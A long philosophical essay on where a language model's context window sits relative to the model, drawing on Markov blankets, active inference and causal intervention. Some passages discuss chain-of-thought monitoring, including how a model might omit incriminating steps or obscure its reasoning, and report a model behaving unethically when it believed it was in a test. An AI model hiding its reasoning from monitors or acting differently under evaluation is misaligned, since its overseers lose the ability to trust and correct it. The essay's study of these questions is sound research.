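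Suppose a network has 100 layers, and a problem has 300 steps, each of which needs the result of the step before and takes up at least one layer. The network can complete at most 100 steps in one pass, so it has to write down at least two intermediate results before the answer. It probably has to write more, because one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits. Some problems allow shortcuts. For example, a network can add 300 numbers by adding many pairs at once. Without a shortcut, the network can continue the calculation only through the text it has written.

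Some of this text is also meant only for the model's own use. The manager asked for chairs and doesn't need to know that 17 × 3 is 51. If a person did the same calculation mentally, we would call the 51 a thought. Clark has long defended the parity principle, under which a process we would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count as thinking when it happens elsewhere.

A part of a thinking system can contribute without doing any predicting of its own. This is one reply to the objection that written digits are inert and only the network thinks. Clark answers a similar objection about notebooks by comparing them to the stones that some birds swallow to grind their food. The stones do little by themselves, but they help the bird digest and so stay alive.

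However, needing something is different from having it as a part. In *Extended predictive minds*, Facchin distinguishes the claim that outside objects are parts of our thinking machinery from the weaker claim that we can't explain our thinking without mentioning them. Someone who does long division on paper needs the paper whether or not it is part of their mind.

The argument from dependence would also place too much inside the model. The calculation needs the manager's "23" as much as it needs the "340", but few people would call the "23" one of the model's thoughts. The case for counting the "340" as internal is stronger because the model produced it as an intermediate step and sent it to nobody. That argument applies to the model's reasoning but not to the rest of the context window.

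### How much of the calculation passes through the text?

Even for the reasoning, the argument works only if the model uses the written steps to calculate the answer. A model may write "17 × 20 is 340" because it uses that result in the next step. But it may also compute the final answer, 391, in a single pass and then write the same steps as an explanation.

Recent evidence suggests that models need the text less than they used to. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If so, one model may have to write out a sum that a later model can do within its activations. The number of layers still limits every network, so sufficiently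 long problems without shortcuts will still require writing.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The chain of thought must then contain information about what the model is doing that its actions and outputs do not. OpenAI also reports that researchers worry this advantage could disappear with changes in training methods or data, or with continued scaling.

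*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's documentation for its model Astra. The documentation reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour than the chains of thought of earlier models.

These monitoring results are only indirect evidence about where the calculation happens. A chain of thought could become less revealing because the model does more of the calculation in its activations. But the model could also leave out incriminating steps, or use words in a way that readers misunderstand. In Levy and colleagues' example, a program adds 10 to every number it writes down, yet the calculation still passes entirely through the text. Wang and colleagues' finding is more relevant because it concerns what a model can do without writing.

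A researcher could test a particular case by editing the reasoning while the model is running, for example by changing "340" to "350" before the model adds 51. If the model answers 401, the calculation went through the text. If it still answers 391, either it had the answer already or it detected the error. The result could differ between models, so one model might use the written "340" in its calculation while its successor writes it only as an explanation.

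Monitoring also weakens the claim that the reasoning is addressed to nobody. If a company runs software that reads the chain of thought and stops the agent when it finds something suspicious, the reasoning affects the outside world as active states do, even if the model wrote it only as a step in its work.

### Reasons to put it on the boundary

The context can also look like a complete record of what has passed between the model and the world. It contains what the manager and the search tool sent the model, and what the model sent back. Together with the weights, that record screens off the model's activations from the manager, as a Markov blanket should.

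But the context includes text that the model never exchanged with anyone else. If the application hides the model's reasoning, the step "17 × 3 = 51" reaches neither the manager nor any tool. Putting that step on the blanket preserves the conditional independence, but it treats every step of a private calculation as an action on the world. The context may also lack text that the model did exchange with others, because software can drop or summarise old messages when a conversation becomes too long for the window.

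The context window keeps a record of tokens after they have been received or sent. If a manager's request includes a limit of £400, the request reaches the model once, when the program first writes it into the context. After that, the network uses the stored words as a memory whenever it needs the limit. Similarly, a phone log may list everyone who called a household, but the calls came in through the telephone line. The argument for placing the context window on the boundary therefore works well for the arrival and sending of tokens, but less well for the store that keeps them afterwards.

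### Can a Markov blanket choose between the placements?

Some philosophers think a Markov blanket can do more than describe a boundary we have already chosen. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, in *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, agree with Hohwy that a blanket marks the limits of the mind, but they deny that it lies at the edge of the brain. They note that blankets occur at many scales, from large molecules to whole people, and they choose the one around the system that keeps prediction error low on average and over the long run.

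A spider relies on its web to catch food, so Kirchhoff and Kiverstein draw the blanket around the spider and the web together. They also draw one around Otto and his notebook. Otto, a character in a thought experiment by Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers, has mild Alzheimer's disease and keeps important information in the notebook. Without it, his expectations would often be wrong. Because he maintains and consults the notebook, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein count it as part of the model that reduces his prediction errors.

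Of the four kinds of text, the saved note comes closest to Otto's notebook. Suppose the manager's first message the next morning is about chairs. With invented numbers, the model might give the word "chairs" a probability of 1/64 without the note and 1/4 with it, so the note reduces the surprisal from 6 bits to 2. But the surprisal would fall by just as much if the manager had pasted in the same words, because any relevant text helps prediction, whoever wrote it. To count the note but not the pasted words, we have to rely on the other part of the Otto case, that the agent itself maintains the note.

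Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's criterion works badly for the reasoning. If the software deletes the "340" once the model has answered, the "340" can't reduce anyone's errors over the long run, so the criterion seems to exclude it. Yet the model may have relied on it at the very next step, whereas the note had no effect until morning.

Facchin describes the same problem in a brain. A child loses part of her brain after a severe head injury and lives a long life without it. The lost region did little to reduce prediction error over her whole life, but it was surely part of her thinking while it worked. Likewise, deleted reasoning was part of the calculation while the model was using it.

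Facchin also argues that the criterion counts too many things as parts of the mind. Clothes help to keep body temperature near 36.6°C, which on the free energy principle is one of the states that people expect to be in. They do this throughout life, but they are not part of anyone's thinking. Facchin points out that the liver also helps to regulate temperature, and most people keep the same one, so the problem remains even if clothes are excluded because people change them. Similarly, the fans that cool a data centre protect a language model's computation from faults for as long as anyone runs the model, but they are not part of its reasoning.

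Hohwy uses nearly the same criterion as Kirchhoff and Kiverstein but reaches the opposite conclusion. Hohwy says that a person who shoots a tiger reduces prediction error for a moment with the help of a gun, but that the nervous system is what most plausibly reduces it over the long run. Facchin takes this disagreement as a sign that blankets do not make the boundaries of the mind any easier to find.

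Clark suggests that we identify an agent with a process that keeps rebuilding its boundaries, instead of looking for a single correct blanket. A caterpillar becomes a butterfly with a different body, diet and way of moving, so no fixed blanket surrounds the insect throughout its life. A blind person's cane is part of their sensing equipment while they use it, but just another object when they have lost it. Which boundary we emphasise depends on what we want to explain.

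On this view, a context window's position relative to the boundary can change. A saved note could be part of the agent while a run is using it and an ordinary file when no run is. Hohwy objects that counting the notebook as part of the mind creates two overlapping agents, the person without the notebook and the person with it. This seems a minor problem for language models, because people already distinguish a network that serves thousands of conversations from the agent in one of those conversations.

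A harder problem for Clark is that our interests may not determine what a thing's parts are. As Facchin says, being interested only in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, doesn't show that the hippocampus is the whole mind. Likewise, an engineer debugging the network can treat the context as outside the model, but that doesn't show that it is outside.

Bruineberg and colleagues object in general to treating blankets as boundaries, because moving from a feature of a model to a boundary in the world requires assumptions beyond the mathematics. Facchin grants those assumptions for the sake of argument, but objects that we have to identify a system before we can find its blanket, so we can't use the blanket to determine what belongs to the system. Facchin cites Menary and Gillett (2020) as holding that the free energy principle doesn't itself imply that blankets are real boundaries,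 and that people who treat them as real have tacitly adopted a Platonic or Pythagorean metaphysics, roughly the view that reality is mathematical at bottom.

If any of these objections is right, finding a valid blanket around the network, with or without the context, doesn't show whether the context is inside the model. Rejecting blankets as a test isn't a reason to place the context outside, either. Facchin believes that minds sometimes extend into the world, but thinks the case for this has to rest on something other than blankets. For text in a context window, we can ask who wrote it, who can change it, and what the calculation does with it.

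### Four kinds of text in the same window

These questions have different answers for the four kinds of text, so no single placement fits the whole window. If everything in the window is outside the model, then when the model is halfway through a sum, the first half of its calculation is part of its environment. If everything is inside, anyone who can send the model a message can write part of its internal state. If everything is on the boundary, each private step counts as an exchange with the environment.

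| Text | Placement that fits best | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | boundary (sensory) | little, although it later serves as a memory |
| The price from the search tool | boundary (sensory) | counting the tool as part of the agent |
| The model's reasoning | inside | an outside reader or editor, or a calculation that doesn't use the text |
| The saved note | outside in the file, sensory when loaded | a file that only the agent can write to and that every run loads |

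The manager's request is the easiest to place. The manager wrote it, and the model has to infer what the manager meant, such as whether £400 includes delivery. If the manager later lowers the limit to £350, the change arrives as another message, and the model has to work out that it replaces the first limit. We would expect new evidence from outside to arrive this way. The old message still works as a memory of the first limit, so a strict version of the inside partition could call it internal after it arrives. But that would not distinguish a limit the manager set from one the model chose.

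Tool results are similar, except that the model's output triggers them. The price of £17 came from a shop's web page, which may be out of date, so there is reason to treat it as evidence about the shop. A calculator's result needs less checking. Hohwy's account of notebooks fits both cases because it explains our reliance on an outside object by how accurate we expect its information to be. The model could rely on the calculator almost completely and on the web page somewhat less, while both remained outside it.

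We could instead treat the calculator like Clark's cane and count it as part of the agent, if the agent uses it in every run and never checks the result. The calculator's answer would then be internal, like a result from one of the network's own layers, while the shop's price would still be sensory. So tool results can be placed differently even though they arrive in the same format and after the same marker.

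A model's written reasoning is internal when the model uses it in the calculation and nobody else reads or edits it during the run. Models differ in how much they need to write, so we can't tell from the text alone whether the model used it. If an outside reader can stop the run, the text is also an active state. A developer who changes "340" to "350" in the text changes an internal state directly, unless we count the edited number as new sensory input.

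The saved note is emitted text when the model writes it and received text when the next run loads it, even if every word is the same. In between, it is in a file that other people may be able to open. Suppose a colleague changes "£391" to "£319" overnight. If the file is part of the agent, the colleague has altered the agent's memory without going through the blanket. It is simpler to say that the colleague changed something in the world and the agent read it the next morning.

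The company may also have replaced the model overnight. The new model would then be reading its predecessor's note, which is more like reading a colleague's handover than remembering. Even the same model has only what is written in the note. If the £391 excluded delivery and the note omits this, the new run can't recover it from the earlier activations, because they no longer exist.

The case for counting the note as internal is stronger if only the agent can write to the file and every run loads and updates it. The agent then maintains the file as Otto maintains his notebook. But the system that has this memory is the whole series of runs plus the file. For the single run that starts in the morning, the note still arrives from outside.

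Sorting text into four kinds becomes harder when software replaces a long conversation with a summary. For example, the summary "The limit is £400, the price is £17 and the total is £391" combines a user's message, a tool result and a piece of reasoning. If the model wrote the summary, it produced all the words, including those that state the manager's limit. If the summary wrongly gives the limit as £500, the model can't check it against the original message, which is no longer in the window. A summary is closest to a saved note, because it keeps information for later use and replaces the original source.

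## Does next-token prediction treat acting and perceiving alike?

Next-token prediction treats acting and perceiving alike in a narrow sense. A language model uses the same function to predict the next token whether it is about to write or read that token, and the token then enters the context in the same way. A deployed language model only partly fits the larger claim of active inference, that both acting and perceiving reduce the mismatch between predictions and sensations.

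### The same function for both

Write x₁, …, xₜ for the tokens in the context and f for the network with its fixed weights. The claim of symmetry then has two parts:

probabilities for the next token = f(x₁, …, xₜ)

new context = (x₁, …, xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

In a given context, neither a token's predicted probability nor its embedding depends on whether the network or a user produced it. If the context is "The pavement is", the network might give "slippery" a probability of 1/8. The probability is the same whether the sampling code is about to draw the next token or a user has already typed "The pavement is slippery" and the network is processing the sentence. Once "slippery" is in the context, its embedding is also the same in both cases.

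A model can still make different predictions for the user's and the assistant's turns, because role markers are part of the input to f. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Sydney" a fair probability in a user's turn, because people often make that mistake, and almost none in the assistant's turn.

Kulveit and colleagues find it striking that deployed models do not distinguish outputs from inputs. They compare this to a person who cannot tell their own actions from outside influences, as in the psychiatric condition called delusion of control. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit gives the example of a model that invents some experts on a subject. The invention becomes part of the context, where it is "indistinguishable from your sensory input". If the model goes on as though it had read about these experts, it makes a causal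 error, because its own guess is no evidence that they exist.

The comparison with delusion of control is limited, because people with the condition have lost a normal human ability that the standard design of a language model does not provide. Kulveit suggests only that the condition may be very weak evidence that brains and language models are not so different.

A trained network could still learn to tell the two kinds of text apart. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for signs of this in OLMo-3, a model with 32 billion parameters. They measured the entropy of its predictions, which is the average surprisal if the next token is drawn from the predicted distribution. The base model was about equally uncertain when reading its own text and text by other models, although post-training changed this.

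### Acting as making a prediction come true

Suppose you predict that you will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but your hand is empty. You can remove the mismatch by giving up the prediction, which active inference calls perception, or by picking up the cup, which it calls action. Kulveit explained to Filan that the brain turns the prediction into movement by also predicting where your muscles are most likely to be if you are going to be holding the cup.

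On this reading, a language model also acts by making its own prediction come true. If it gives "wet" a probability of 1/2, the sampling code writes "wet" half the time. The model needs no separate mechanism for choosing words.

Filan objected that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. We should change a belief that doesn't match the world, but we try to change the world to match a desire. A picture of your hand holding the cup might also match the predicted image, but looking at the picture can't replace picking up the cup.

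Kulveit agreed that acting and perceiving differ but placed the difference at the edge of the body rather than deep in the brain. If your muscles could not contract and only reported their position while somebody else moved your arm, your brain would predict these reports as it predicts any other sensation. If the muscles could then move slightly towards the prediction, so that a muscle contracted to 0.6 moved towards a predicted 0.75, the brain could carry on with much the same computation, but its prediction would now work as a command.

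In a language model, the sampling code acts as the muscle by turning predictions into tokens. Suppose a program builds a text by taking each token from the model with probability λ and from a person otherwise. The model only reads when λ = 0 and only writes when λ = 1. The network computes its predictions the same way for any λ, but their effect on the text depends on who supplies the next token. If we raised the model's probability for "wet" from 0.5 to 0.9, "wet" would appear in 90% of cases instead of 50% when the model supplies the token, but just as often as before when a person does.

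A July 2026 post, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, defines actions as a subset of the beliefs that become more likely to be true when the predictor holds them, such as "I grab that glass of water". By this definition, a prediction of "wet" can be an action when the sampling code draws the token, but is only a forecast when a person is typing. The model computes the same function in both cases, so we can only tell them apart by what its output causes.

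### The surprisal of writing and reading

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible tokens. Their surprisals are 0.515, 2.322 and 3.322 bits. The average surprisal depends on how the next token is chosen.

| Who or what picks the token | How often each token occurs | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Code that always takes the likeliest token | 1, 0, 0 | 0.51 bits |
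| Code that samples at temperature 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.70 bits |
| Code that samples at temperature 1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.16 bits |
| A writer with different habits | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 2.46 bits |

The third row, for example, is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322. The model's own samples have lower average surprisal under the model than this writer's text does, as the active-inference reading suggests.

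A formula that Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, applies to training shows why. Write p for the model's probabilities and r for the frequencies with which the tokens actually occur:

average surprisal = entropy of r + D[ r ‖ p ]

For the writer, the two terms are 1.49 bits, from the writer's own unpredictability, and 0.97 bits, from the model's mistaken expectations. We can remove the second term by changing p to match r, as learning does, or by letting the model write, which makes r match p. This is the best mathematical case for treating perceiving and acting alike, because both reduce the same term.

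However, sampling does not minimise surprisal. When a model samples at temperature 1, the second term is zero, but the model's entropy of 1.16 bits remains. Always choosing the most likely token would lower the average surprisal to 0.51 bits. Low surprisal also does not show that the model wrote the text. If a person used the three tokens with frequencies 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the model's average surprisal would be only 0.70 bits, which is lower than for its own samples.

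Taking the most likely token each time may not minimise surprisal over a longer text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely tokens can follow A, but only one can follow B. Code that takes the most likely token chooses A, and the two tokens together have a surprisal of 4.06 bits, compared with 1.32 bits if it had chosen B.

An agent that minimised its future surprisal would look ahead and choose B. Over a long text, it might keep repeating the same phrase, because it could predict that almost perfectly. Levine describes the corresponding objection to active inference, that an animal that only wanted to avoid surprise would look for a dark, quiet room and stay there.

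### Expected free energy

Active inference answers the dark-room objection by giving perception and action different quantities to minimise. As *From Representation to Enactment* (2025) explains in its glossary, variational free energy governs inference about the present. For choosing among courses of action, called policies, the theory uses expected free energy. In Levine's version, the expected free energy of a policy π is

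G(π) = Σₜ E[ −log g(xₜ) ] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ)

Here xₜ is a future observation, zₜ is the hidden state of the world at that time, and E averages over the observations the agent expects if it follows π. The goal distribution g gives high probability to the observations the agent would like to receive, so the first term is surprisal measured against the goal rather than the agent's forecast. An agent whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising in this sense even if it predicted the cold accurately, so it puts on a coat. The second term, I, is the mutual information, or how much the agent expects the observation to reveal about the hidden state.

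Suppose a user writes "Tell me about Mercury" and is equally likely to mean the planet or the element. An assistant can briefly describe both, and the user will reply "Thanks" whichever one they meant. Or it can ask which one the user means, and the user will answer "the planet" or "the element". Let the goal distribution give "Thanks" a probability of 0.4 and each of the other two replies 0.3.

| Policy | Surprisal against the goal | Information gained | Expected free energy |
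|---|---|---|---|
| Describe both | 1.32 bits | 0 bits | 1.32 bits |
| Ask which one | 1.74 bits | 1 bit | 0.74 bits |

An active inference agent would ask, even though it slightly prefers being thanked, because it would learn from the answer what the user wants. Da Costa and colleagues illustrate the same tendency to seek informative observations with the example of switching on a light in the dark.

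A language model might also output a question about which Mercury the user means, but ordinary generation has no step that works out the possible replies and how informative they would be. The model will often output the question if it is a likely continuation of the assistant's turn. We can't tell from the question alone which kind of system produced it.

Designers can add the missing calculation, as in the conversational system described in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), which scores its possible actions by expected free energy. The score includes how much the user's response would reduce the system's uncertainty about the user. The paper calls replacing predictive accuracy with desired outcomes the central modelling step of active inference, and next-token prediction alone doesn't include that step.

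In one special case, though, ordinary sampling follows from the formula. Da Costa and colleagues make each policy's probability proportional to exp(−G), where G is its expected free energy, just as a network's scores are converted into token probabilities. If each policy consists of writing one token and the goal distribution is the model's own prediction, p, then G = −log p, because the agent learns nothing from seeing a token it chose itself. Since exp(log p) = p, the probabilities over policies are again 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Da Costa and colleagues optionally multiply G by a parameter that controls how decisive the agent is. This parameter corresponds to one divided by the temperature.

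Da Costa and colleagues' agent then takes the most likely action, whereas a language model usually samples its next token. This difference is small. The assumption that the model's goal is to observe whatever it predicts is more doubtful.

Researchers disagree about whether active inference needs expected free energy. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* argues that standard approximation methods can infer an agent's future sensations without it. If that is right, it matters less that a language model lacks expected free energy. But the agent's predictions must favour the sensations it would have in its steady state, so the theory still needs something like a goal distribution.

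### Are likely sequences desires?

A continuation can be probable without anyone preferring it. Given the beginning of a crime report, a model may predict with probability 0.7 that the victim died, even if the detective in the report hopes that the victim survived. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the characters that appear in generated text from the "simulator" that produces them, which is the base model plus its sampling code. It argues that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own.

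Tschantz, who proposed treating the whole grid of tokens as the interface between model and world, replies that active inference already defines desires as probabilities. Wanting a blood temperature of 37°C means assigning a high probability to observing it. By the same definition, a model that has read "The cat sat on" wants to observe "the mat", and writes those words to make that happen. This definition of desire is standard in active inference. Da Costa and colleagues likewise build an agent's preferences into its model as outcomes to which the model assigns a higher probability.

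To show that such desires could guide behaviour, Tschantz imagines a language model trained to write about the history of human tools. An outside process occasionally inserts random, improbable tokens. The model observes them and steers the text back towards more probable sequences, much as an animal restores its temperature. If the insertions follow a pattern, the model adapts to it, for example by writing about the Bronze Age when they all relate to bronze.

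The bronze example also shows how these desires differ from an animal's. An animal that becomes cold does not start wanting to be cold, but a single word from outside can change what the model wants. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to its text being about the Stone Age and 10% to the Bronze Age, and that "bronze" is ten times as likely in a Bronze Age text. By Bayes' rule, one inserted "bronze" raises the probability of the Bronze Age to 53%, so if the model wanted to write about the Stone Age before, it now slightly favors the Bronze Age.

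An experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey also gives some reason to doubt the steering. They had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue passages of web text at several temperatures. A high temperature makes the sampling code choose improbable tokens more often, so it resembles Tschantz's outside process. At temperature 1 the entropy of the predictions stayed roughly level, but at a high temperature it rose as the text went on. A system that reliably corrected such disturbances should not become steadily less certain of what comes next, though the texts may still have returned to their topics at times.

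Kulveit told Filan that active inference usually handles this problem in animals by assuming that evolution supplied "fixed priors", predictions about things like body temperature that don't change in response to contrary evidence. The animal has to change its circumstances instead. Kulveit accepted that a model with only pretraining has no real equivalent, though post-training is meant to hold some of its beliefs fixed, such as what a helpful assistant would say.

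*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* defends a version of Tschantz's view that defines goals more narrowly, as outcomes the predictor considers probable and believes depend on its own actions. "I will be hydrated" can qualify. "The sun will rise" does not, because it would happen anyway, and "I will freeze" does not, because it is improbable. Under this definition, the victim's death is not a goal when the model is reading a true crime report, but it can be one when the model is writing a crime story.

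The post accepts that consequence and cites the behaviour of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as support. When Gemini concluded it was in a test, it still behaved unethically about a quarter of the time. In one case it remarked that the misconduct "perfectly fits the scenario". The post takes this as a sign that the model continues the most coherent story instead of pursuing a stable preference. But a model with preferences might behave the same way if it thought nobody in a test could be harmed.

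The post's definition also fits ambitious goals poorly. A child may work for years towards an Olympic medal while believing they will probably never win one. The post calls its account incomplete for this reason, and suggests that such goals are biases strong enough to make other beliefs adapt to them. These biases would be similar to Kulveit's fixed priors.

### Reading without an error signal

The symmetry has a different problem with perception. In predictive processing, the brain perceives by correcting its errors. Higher levels send predictions down and lower levels send errors up, and both influence the activity at each level, according to *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025). In Da Costa and colleagues' version, the estimate of the hidden state changes to reduce free energy, and it does so faster than new observations arrive.

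A deployed language model has no such procedure for reading. Suppose a user's message contains "The pavement is slippery", and the activations at "is" would have given "slippery" a probability of 1/8. No step compares that prediction with the actual next word or computes the word's surprisal of 3 bits. When the next token is already known, the software often doesn't convert the activations into probabilities. The network processes "slippery" in one pass through its layers. *ActPC-Geom* (2025) contrasts this single pass with predictive coding, a detailed version of predictive processing in which activations can settle over several rounds.

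This matters less for active inference than for predictive processing. A reasoner can use Bayes' rule to go directly from old probabilities to new ones, without an explicit error signal. Da Costa and colleagues also distinguish active inference as a principle from hypotheses about how brains carry it out, and error correction is part of those hypotheses. A language model could therefore update its expectations well when it reads "slippery" without working the way the brain is thought to. But anyone who describes that update as reducing prediction error has to say where the reduction happens.

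### Errors in training

Prediction errors are most obvious in training, where the computer calculates an error for every token and uses the errors to adjust the weights. The network scores each candidate for the next token, and the error for each score is the candidate's predicted probability, minus 1 if that candidate came next. If the model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third comes next, the errors are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. Training then lowers the first two scores and raises the third.

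*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* points out that predictive processing does not sharply distinguish training from use. On that view, a language model corrects its prediction errors, but much more slowly than a brain does.

This reply explains how the model came to predict well, but it does not make acting and perceiving symmetric within a conversation. Training corrects the weights, which serve every conversation, rather than the model's current estimate of what one user means. Pretraining also separates the two halves of active inference in time. Except in post-training on its own output, the model writes nothing while it learns from text, and its weights no longer change by the time it writes.

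Updating the weights during conversations would not make acting and perceiving equivalent either, because the model would learn from the user's words but, on average, not from its own. The average errors are 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4 for the writer who uses the tokens with frequencies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so reading this writer would change the model. The average errors are all zero for the model's own samples at temperature 1, because the tokens occur as often as the model predicts.

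### Can attention correct errors?

Some researchers think transformers correct errors within a single pass through the network, while the weights stay fixed. Their evidence comes from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Suppose the prompt gives two pairs of numbers, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks what 3 should become. One way to find the answer is to guess a multiplier w, measure the error on each example, and adjust w to reduce the errors. This is gradient descent, which is also how training adjusts a model's weights.

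When w is 0, the errors on the two examples are 2 and 4. Each round of training multiplies each error by its input, adds the results and increases w by a tenth of the total. The first round raises w to 1, which reduces the errors to 1 and 2. The second raises w to 1.5, and the third to 1.75. The answer for 3 goes from 0 to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, approaching the correct value of 6.

A simplified form of attention can do this arithmetic. The input in the question serves as the query, the inputs in the examples as keys, and the errors as values, so each layer can carry out one round. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives such a construction and reports strong evidence that small attention-only networks learn it when trained on simple regression tasks, where the goal is to find a numerical rule that fits some examples. Deeper networks learned an accelerated version.

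Other researchers dispute which algorithm the networks use. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a second-order method, which also accounts for how quickly the slope of the error changes, so it can reach the answer in fewer rounds. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) supports a form of gradient descent in which the step sizes adapt to the data, but cautions that it is hard even to state mathematically what learning gradient descent would mean for functions in general. Fitting a line through a few points is also a very different task from working out what a user means by "Mercury".

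Even if large models use gradient descent on their prompts, they may not be correcting the kind of error that matters for predictive processing. In the example, the network measures how badly a rule fits the pairs it has read. Predictive processing requires it to compare its prediction at one token with the token that arrived next. Tschantz suggests that attention could be read as making this kind of comparison, between a sequence and the same sequence shifted by one token, but does not claim to have shown it.

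*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports neurons that seem to track another kind of error, a change in how likely the model is to solve a problem. In one mathematics problem that the model had seemed unlikely to solve, their activity jumped around the 200th token, when the model reached a key conclusion. In another, which it had seemed likely to solve, their activity fell when the model made a mistake. These are correlations, and they concern success at a task rather than the next token.

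Asvin G. and Lindsey come closest to finding the error that predictive processing requires. They sorted the activations in one layer of Llama-3.1-70B by the surprisal of the token that had just arrived, and found that the averages formed an orderly curve. The network therefore represents how unexpected its latest input was, although nobody designed it to. To see what this affects, they held a context fixed, appended tokens of different surprisal, and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. With S for the surprisal of the token and H and H′ for the entropy before and after it, the results roughly followed a straight line:

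(H′ − H) / H ≈ α (S − H) / H + β

For the model that predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the fraction on the right is −0.56 if the most likely token arrives, which would make the next prediction more certain, and 1.87 if the least likely token arrives, which would make it less certain. The slope α was similar in the base and post-trained models, and β was close to zero when they read ordinary web text.

Asvin G. and Lindsey then changed the activations directly. Moving them towards the high-surprisal end of the curve raised the entropy of the output, and moving them towards the low end reduced it, in the base model as well. So the trained network constructs and uses something like an error signal, although the procedure for reading a token doesn't include one. The researchers have not identified how it does this. Their experiments show that the signal affects the confidence of the next prediction,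 but not that the network uses it to correct a mistaken reading of the text.

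## Does a language model tell its own words from words it receives?

A language model that treats its own words like anyone else's can use a guess as if it were information, as in Kulveit's example of the invented experts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and picks the name "Maxwell" at random. The model may then continue as though a user had supplied the name.

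The answer also affects how we divide up the model. Under the boundary partition, we can label an emitted token as active for as long as it stays in the context, or as active when the code samples it and sensory when the network reads it back. The influence rules allow both options, and the possibility of prefill favours the second. If the network processes its own words differently from other people's, that would be a reason to prefer the first.

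### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the mistake to a problem with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

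Write θ for the box that holds the prize, a for the box opened and o for its contents. The model predicts the expert well. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 beforehand, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly expects a prize:

P(o = prize | a) = Σ_θ P(o = prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

The sum equals 1 because of its last factor. The expert opens box 1 only if the prize is there, so seeing the expert open it shows that the prize is in box 1.

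Now suppose the model has to choose a box itself. It imitates the expert by picking each box with probability 1/2, and its choice goes into the record. Applying the same formula to this choice gives probability 1 that the chosen box holds a prize, yet half the time it holds a frog. The formula conditions on the choice, which means treating it as evidence, but the model chose at random, so its choice carries no information about the boxes.

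The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside. An intervention, written do(a), gives no evidence about the variable's usual causes, so each arrangement keeps its probability of 1/2:

P(o = prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(o = prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

The two formulas differ only in the last factor. Under the second, the model can still learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having opened it.

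A model that conditions on its own choices may not recover when the evidence goes against it. Ortega and colleagues show this with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates this expert starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Bayes' rule then gives two different results:

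conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

If the model treats its pull as an intervention, the probability that arm 3 is best falls from 20% to about 8%, as it should after a loss. If it conditions on the pull, the probability rises to 33%, because it treats the pull as an expert's choice, which outweighs the loss. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for twenty rounds. With conditioning, the model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. With intervention, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three.

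Text has the same structure if θ stands for whatever a writer knows and the model does not. People who write that Maxwell is the author of a paper usually have some reason to think so, and a model that predicts their text well will treat the name as informative. A language model applies the same function to a token whether it emitted or received it, so by default it conditions on everything in its context. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the model itself produced the second word of a text, this gives the wrong prediction for the fourth:

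P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ≠ P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃)

They illustrate this with an imagined restaurant assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it twice, and each time the assistant agrees but then returns to cheeseburgers.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related error, in which a model draws the wrong conclusion about who is playing from its own choice. In their card game, a player picks hearts or diamonds three times. Starting with hearts wins half the time, whatever the player picks next. Starting with diamonds wins only if the player picks diamonds twice more. Among people who play at random and win, only a third started with diamonds, so a model that imitates these winners starts with diamonds a third of the time. But after starting with diamonds, the model would always pick diamonds twice more and win. It plays too cautiously because it treats its first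 move as the move of a random player, who would probably pick hearts later and lose.

### When the error disappears

Conditioning and intervening give the same answer when nothing relevant is hidden. If somebody tells the model where the prize is, its choice can't add evidence about the boxes. Ortega and colleagues add that the difference is small when the rest of the context reveals most of what the expert knew. For example, if a user pastes in the first page of the paper, with the author's name, the model is unlikely to be misled by its own guess.

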